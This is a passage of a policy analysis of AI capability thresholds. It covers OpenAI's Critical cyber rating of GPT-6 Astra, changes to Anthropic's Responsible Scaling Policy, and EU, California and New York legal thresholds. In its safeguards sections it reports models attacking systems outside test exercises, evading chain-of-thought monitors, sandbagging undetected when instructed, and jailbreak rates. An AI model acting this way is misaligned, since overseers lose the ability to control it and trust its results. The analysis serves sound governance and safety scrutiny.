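On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

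OpenAI's September announcement used the Critical threshold from version 2 of its framework. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have published a new version before the release.

### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because Astra's training data could have included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

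Expert assessments provided more direct evidence. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra succeeded against a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also defeated an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

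Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In ten longer exercises, Astra succeeded at least once in nine and Sol in six. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each success cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

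The Critical definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's published expert assessments describe two. Irregular's result does not contradict those assessments, because a failed attempt is weaker evidence about what a model can do than a successful one. OpenAI had to use judgement to generalise from two systems to many, which the framework allows. The rating was probably right, but outsiders could check only part of the case for it.

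OpenAI ran its expert assessments in a laboratory setting and gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Irregular ran its tests in isolated environments without access to the public internet.

A real company might notice an intruder and shut it out, just as a hospital can save a patient who swallowed a dose that kills untreated rats. The results are therefore strong evidence about Astra's capability but weak evidence about how often real attacks would succeed, which also depends on whether attackers can get around the model's safeguards.

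### One model with different levels of access

OpenAI noted that Astra's benchmark results in the 1 September announcement reflect Daybreak Blue, a restricted setting for approved cyber defenders, and not the default setting. When asked to build a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 92% of the tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 76.9% and 7.4%.

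Testing the less restricted version is the right way to measure hazard, since an attacker may get around the refusals or steal the model. But the public uses a more restricted version in ChatGPT than the one OpenAI rated Critical. Astra can be Critical and still pose a low risk in its default setting if the safeguards hold. Some other schemes grade access separately, which would make this difference visible.

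OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that cannot prove a flaw is real may leave it unrepaired, so restrictions meant to hinder attackers can leave some defenders worse off.

The Critical rating means that OpenAI believes the model can do what the definition describes when it has the right tools and access. It doesn't indicate how often the model succeeds, what an attempt costs or who can make one. The rating also has no upper limit, so a much stronger model would get the same one, just as GHS Category 1 for oral toxicity covers every substance with an LD50 of 5 mg/kg or less. The High rating is broad too. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September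 it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in Astra's family.

### How OpenAI judged the safeguards

The framework specifies the security and safeguards a High model needs. Version 2 contains no such standard for Critical models, and it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified one.

The 1 September announcement comes closest to a published standard. It sets two aims for the safeguards, which must robustly prevent people from using Astra to attack well-protected systems and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission. The announcement gives no threshold for meeting either aim. OpenAI then applied the framework's general test of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

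OpenAI made the judgement internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviewed a report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. A committee of the board oversees such decisions. Outside organisations tested Astra, but none had the power to stop the release. OpenAI published a summary of the safeguards report and withheld details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public cannot check part of the decision.

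Some of the evidence about misuse is encouraging. In a test that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

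A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would get through at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however. OpenAI also uses separate systems to check what Astra writes and block dangerous answers, and it can restrict or ban accounts. Four outside firms tested the model with these protections in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it has addressed.

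The evidence about unauthorised actions is weaker. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing a very hard task could break into nearby systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's own simulated exercises before the release, however, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often remarked that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on real networks could be better or worse.

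Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that also see the model's actions catch more, so monitoring still has value, but this weakness affects one of the two dangers OpenAI said it had to control.

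### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Some critics thought OpenAI should have declared a Critical model before Astra. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) quoted campaigners who believed the models behind the Hugging Face breach had already met the definition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have suitable safeguards before it continued. OpenAI did not answer directly but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

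Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed with the critics' reading but said the wording was open to dispute. A model must be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have been serious enough. OpenAI later wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Irregular's results are consistent with a lower rating for Sol, which solved far fewer challenges than Astra. They do not show which rating was right for the unreleased model, which was more capable than Sol.

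The duties attached to High have caused a similar dispute. As in chemical regulation, whether a duty applies can depend on a few words in the rule. In February, critics accused OpenAI of leaving out a required protection against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability.

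Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt is also a matter of interpretation. In OpenAI's favour, the rule only required it to specify the safeguards before continuing, and it had specified many of them by the time it declared Astra Critical. It also stopped work that fell short of the new rules. However, some Astra development continued throughout August under stricter controls. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach and began before OpenAI had raised the possibility of a Critical rating. On 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of the model.

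OpenAI's conduct fits the text of the rule, but "halt" suggests a more complete stop than OpenAI made. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because the company that must halt also writes the standard that lets it resume. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* doubted that such a pause would survive commercial pressure without an outside referee. Still, the rating led OpenAI to delay a valuable product, pay for extra monitoring and keep some functions from most customers. Anthropic has changed its policy on similar questions several times.

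### A grade for the danger or for the evidence

On 7 August, "cannot rule out" described the evidence, because OpenAI did not yet know whether Astra had a Critical ability. Over the next few weeks, it ran more tests until it was convinced that Astra did. The model may have changed a little in that time, but the company attributed its new conclusion to the additional evidence. This is like reclassifying a chemical from a "suspected" to a "presumed" carcinogen.

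OpenAI imposed strict controls as soon as it reached the first conclusion. This was sensible, because waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model poorly protected, and OpenAI could relax the controls if later tests were reassuring. It kept the two findings distinct in its announcements and did not call Astra Critical until September.

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity means that testers saw the ability in use, while its High rating in biology means that OpenAI could not rule out the ability. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because it exceeded the warning level on three of four tests. On one of them, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly and refused many of the rest. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the warning level of 80%. The true score could be on either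 side of that level. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. The ratings alone do not show whether an ability has been demonstrated, but OpenAI could make this clear by adding "demonstrated" or "not ruled out" to each published rating.

Ratings below a threshold need the same care, because a model might hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in secret. This doesn't show that Astra held back in its real tests, since here it was following instructions. The problem doesn't affect the cybersecurity rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack by trying less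 hard.

The finding that Astra is not Critical in biology is more vulnerable. It depends on low scores in four tests, three of them new, and OpenAI describes their warning levels as preliminary. Astra scored well below most of those levels. On a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, for example, Astra's best score was 0.40 and the warning level was 0.60. This margin is reassuring only if the scores reflect the best Astra can do.

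## Anthropic's changing capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra against a threshold it had written more than a year earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrites its thresholds more often. In September 2023, it became the first AI company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, five of them that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog, so readers can trace how the scale has changed since the first version.

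### One name for a model and its safeguards

Anthropic built the first version of its policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards. It arranged these steps as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

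At first, "ASL" referred to both a model's grade and a set of controls. The chemical equivalent would be using "Category 2" for both a poison's hazard level and the way it must be stored.

The 2023 version also required Anthropic to repeat its tests at least every three months and spend 1% of computing power on elicitation. Anthropic had to leave a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

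Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

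### More flexibility in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made "ASL" refer only to safeguards, so "ASL-3" has since described how well Anthropic guards a model and only indirectly what the model can do. The policy defined dangerous levels of ability separately, as "capability thresholds", each with its own required safeguards. This separated the hazard from the controls on exposure and let Anthropic tighten the controls for one ability without moving the whole model up a level.

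Version 2.0 also removed the fixed tests, the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said it dropped the old rules because the best tests changed too quickly for its board to approve them in advance, and because nobody could yet calculate a precise buffer. It also extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

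At the same time, Anthropic admitted breaking some of the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the danger minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. That response is reasonable for a three-day delay but less reassuring for the buffer, because a safety margin is still needed even when it can't be measured.

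In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It argued that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The GHS has separate hazard classes for a similar reason, since a substance can be very poisonous without being flammable.

Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic now also excluded other sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

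Anthropic explained that ASL-3 mainly guards against many people using an unprotected model to make weapons. It thought a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. But a single insider who published the weights would give everyone an unprotected copy. Stopping such a person is difficult, so the exclusion may have been sensible. Because of the timing, though, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the exclusion because it thought the threat was small or because it could not meet the older standard before the release.

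### Version 3.0: plans, advice and reports

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

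Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had only one threshold for AI research, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had previously used this description for the higher threshold.

The new version gave two lists of measures for each threshold, one for Anthropic and one for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its future models, but the new version listed this only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also stopped specifying controls for models much more capable than current ones and instead asked for a "strong argument" that such models were safe.

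The implied promise to pause disappeared too. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot yet make a strong argument for safety. It must also delay the model if all its rivals at that level have strong protections but it does not.

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months that covers some unreleased models and explains why the company decided to proceed. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

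### The thresholds for novel weapons and AI research

In May 2026, version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help attackers, such as an expert-backed team | Take the place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would need |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

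The new wording covers less deadly weapons than the old one, but fewer kinds of help in making them. A model that could replace a leading specialist in designing a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that made an expert team much faster at building something far worse, without replacing its scarcest expert, might cross only the old one. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon.

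The threshold for AI research changed twice. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explained that doubling the rate of progress meant making two years' progress in one, not doubling researchers' productivity. Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold to meet the threshold.

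In April, version 3.1 compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had ever seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at the fastest past rate of 9-fold, then one year brings two years of expected progress (3 × 3 = 9). That could meet the April threshold but not the July one, which also requires two years of progress at the fastest past rate in one year, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic also changed the condition that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, and now requires that this seem likely.

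Anthropic made the test stricter because it thought the threshold should detect the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster and faster. If AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same speed. This is a good argument about the threshold's purpose, but the stricter test took effect on 8 July, a week before the date at which Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report.

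### A threshold met by forecast

That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and was still the latest at the start of December. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

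In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

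A result of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 resembles an LD50 of 301 mg/kg against a cut-off of 300, because in both cases the uncertainty is much larger than the gap. METR's own estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast by October, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Better tests might narrow the range, but models now score close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a technology blog.

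On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count expected acceleration. But Zinner notes that in the filing Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

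Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so it had declared the threshold met without rewriting that threshold again. This is evidence against the simplest charge of gaming.

The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it once would have. Anthropic must now pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and improve its own search for jailbreaks. Anthropic had already planned much of this, and none of it requires a pause. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the threshold, or if Anthropic's trustees ask for a review. If Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as above it.

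### Learning or moving the line?

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. He thinks the point of a commitment is that companies honour it even when the case seems not to count.

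Others felt misled. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, describes the company as abandoning a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, had already addressed this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. That is one person's memory, but Williams and Freund also found that many people had read the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

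Anthropic first argues in its defence that its thresholds are ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards where it was unsure.

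Anthropic also argues that one company cannot control the risk from a whole industry. If Anthropic paused while its rivals continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. A company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Ambiguity is a good reason to replace poor tests and to act before the evidence is complete. Competition, unlike ambiguity, is a reason to lighten the duties that a threshold triggers, but not to redefine what counts as dangerous. A company that wants to be honest about competition can keep the threshold and admit that it will not do everything the threshold requires. Version 3.0 partly does this by publishing the advice to industry beside Anthropic's own plans.

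Williams and Freund explain that heavy duties also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. However, they criticised the company for still assessing itself and for doing less to promote regulation than its argument about competition implied it should. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

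The direction of the changes gives some indication of which reading is right. The table leaves out version 3.1, which mainly clarified the wording.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | No fixed tests or sixfold buffer |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
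| 2.2, May 2025 | – | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports and a Roadmap | No promise to pause; lower AI-research threshold removed |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees may request outside review | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons count from the scale of COVID-19 | They count only if AI replaces scarce experts |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Second comparison for AI research; fewer employees see full reports |

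Anthropic's policy changes since the start of 2026 have mostly tightened what the company must disclose and loosened what it must do about a dangerous model. Disclosure has had some value. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* revealed that a gap in one of the filters meant to block dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, even though the policy still included that safeguard.

### Who may change a threshold

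Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give advance notice or get anyone else's consent. The officer also decides how to interpret unclear wording.

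A chemical company has far less power over its thresholds than Anthropic has over its own. A power plant with 20.5% ammonia can dilute it but cannot raise the legal threshold to 21%. Governments negotiate the GHS cut-offs, and those for swallowed poisons stayed the same from 2001 to 2023. When manufacturers objected to the classification of titanium dioxide, they had to persuade a court. Suppliers classify many of their own products, so self-assessment is not unique to AI. Anthropic's policy is unusual because one company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, judges the results and decides how to respond.

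Slow public rules also have drawbacks. The European Union took years to classify the chemical that replaced BPA in till receipts. If an AI threshold took as long to revise, it would describe models that nobody used any more. The better lesson from chemistry is that a body other than the graded company should approve changes to the threshold. If no such body exists, the company needs to keep a record that outsiders can check.

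### A record that outsiders could check

Whenever Anthropic changes a threshold, it could publish its newest models' ratings under both the old and the new wording, much as Trevan tested each drug batch alongside a standard sample. If the ratings are the same, the new wording has not yet spared the company any duties. If a model crosses only the old threshold, Anthropic should have to justify the change in much more detail. The changelog gives reasons for many changes but does not include this comparison.

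The record should also show when someone first proposed the change and which test results the company had at the time. A proposal that predates the results is more likely to reflect learning than one that follows a worrying result. The later proposal may still be right, but Anthropic could then apply the old wording to models already in training and the new wording only to later ones.

Anthropic's Roadmap already has some of these features. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each completed or substantially changed goal. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its public reward scheme by January 2027. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, although it judged the result itself.

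Finally, an outside reviewer should be able to see the evidence and publish a verdict. METR did this for Anthropic's first risk report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could veto publication of a later review of misalignment, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A government body with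 the right to see the full evidence could check both judgements.

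## Thresholds in AI law: computing power, users and deaths

Anthropic can change its own thresholds but not those set by law. The European Union, California and New York have each set numerical thresholds in law to determine which AI developers have extra duties, and these thresholds measure quite different things.

| Legal threshold | Where | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | EU | Computing power, as a stand-in for hazard |
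| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | EU | Exposure |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | California, New York | Computing power, as a stand-in for hazard |
| More than $500 million in yearly revenue | California, New York | Company size |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | California | Severity |

### Operations first, users second

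The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

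The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate intimate images without consent, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

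The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level can change. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition because other models improved, even though it was as capable as before. In chemical hazard classification, a poison stays in Category 1 even if a stronger one is discovered.

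A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it can't use its safeguards as evidence. The European Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as a reason to remove the model from the class. Similarly, locking up a chemical doesn't change its category under the GHS.

Annex XIII includes exposure among the criteria the Commission considers when the Commission itself designates a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of registered end-users alongside the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the training data and the computing power. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

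User numbers could have had a larger role, because the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows thresholds to take into account "the number of users it may affect". But in February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note that prioritized a review of the computing threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. For now, developers must notify the Commission based on how much computing they used, regardless of how many people use the model.

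### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Under its safety chapter, they should define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. This rule is useful because it leaves room at the top of the scale, whereas OpenAI's scale has nothing above Critical. But each company decides where its tiers begin, so two companies can grade the same ability differently.

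The code is voluntary. By early 2026, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed at all.

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a "large" one if it also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident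 of a specified kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The law thus uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies have the duties, and deaths and dollar amounts to determine which harms they must look for. The company itself sets the capability threshold that connects the two. The law gives a number for severity but none for likelihood, so it doesn't set a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues describe.

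California's thresholds are also far lower than those some companies set for themselves. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall below the threshold in OpenAI's framework, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company could therefore apply its own thresholds correctly and still miss harms that the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Amendments in 2026 replaced the cost test with a revenue test, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the computing and revenue thresholds now match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*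 explains that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with no customers could spend $1 billion of its investors' money on training a model and still have only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. New York's original cost test would have covered it. The revenue test does spare small firms a burden they may not be able to afford. California's legislature acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation.

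### Why lawmakers count operations

Computing power is easy to estimate before training starts. For many language models, a good approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. The developer has to plan these figures before booking the chips, so the European Commission expects an estimate before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Nobody can test the model's capabilities at that stage because it hasn't been trained yet.

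REACH's tonnage bands have the same appeal, because a company knows how many tonnes it plans to sell long before anyone has studied the substance's effects. However, tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, since more of a substance usually means more contact with it, while computing power is a rough guide to hazard, since models trained with more of it are usually more capable.

The European Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy". Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That seems right. Some false alarms are acceptable if a test follows, but computing power is a bad basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

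The filter also goes out of date as developers get more capability from the same number of operations and as computing gets cheaper. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the EU threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The fullest evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024; 166 took part and 116 finished. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

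| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Computing thresholds should identify models that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use computing power | 0.28 |
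| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed more about whether any threshold should use computing power than about any other statement. When rating its use as a filter, respondents from private companies averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. This difference deserves caution because the private-sector averages seem to come from only about a dozen people. All the ones that Schuett and colleagues report are multiples of one-twelfth.

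Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation with 45 participants, 14 of whom suggested thresholds for how developers deploy a model and how many users it reaches. The laws use this component least. The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea at all, because it included no direct question about that. It also took place before any of these legal duties applied.

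### A capable model below the line

Two techniques can weaken the link between a model's ability and the computing power that the law counts. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. A user can also let a finished model use more computing power on each task.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. It then trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the larger model generated. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, about a third as many as training on a token.

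| Step | Operations | Counts towards the small model? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the large model | 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
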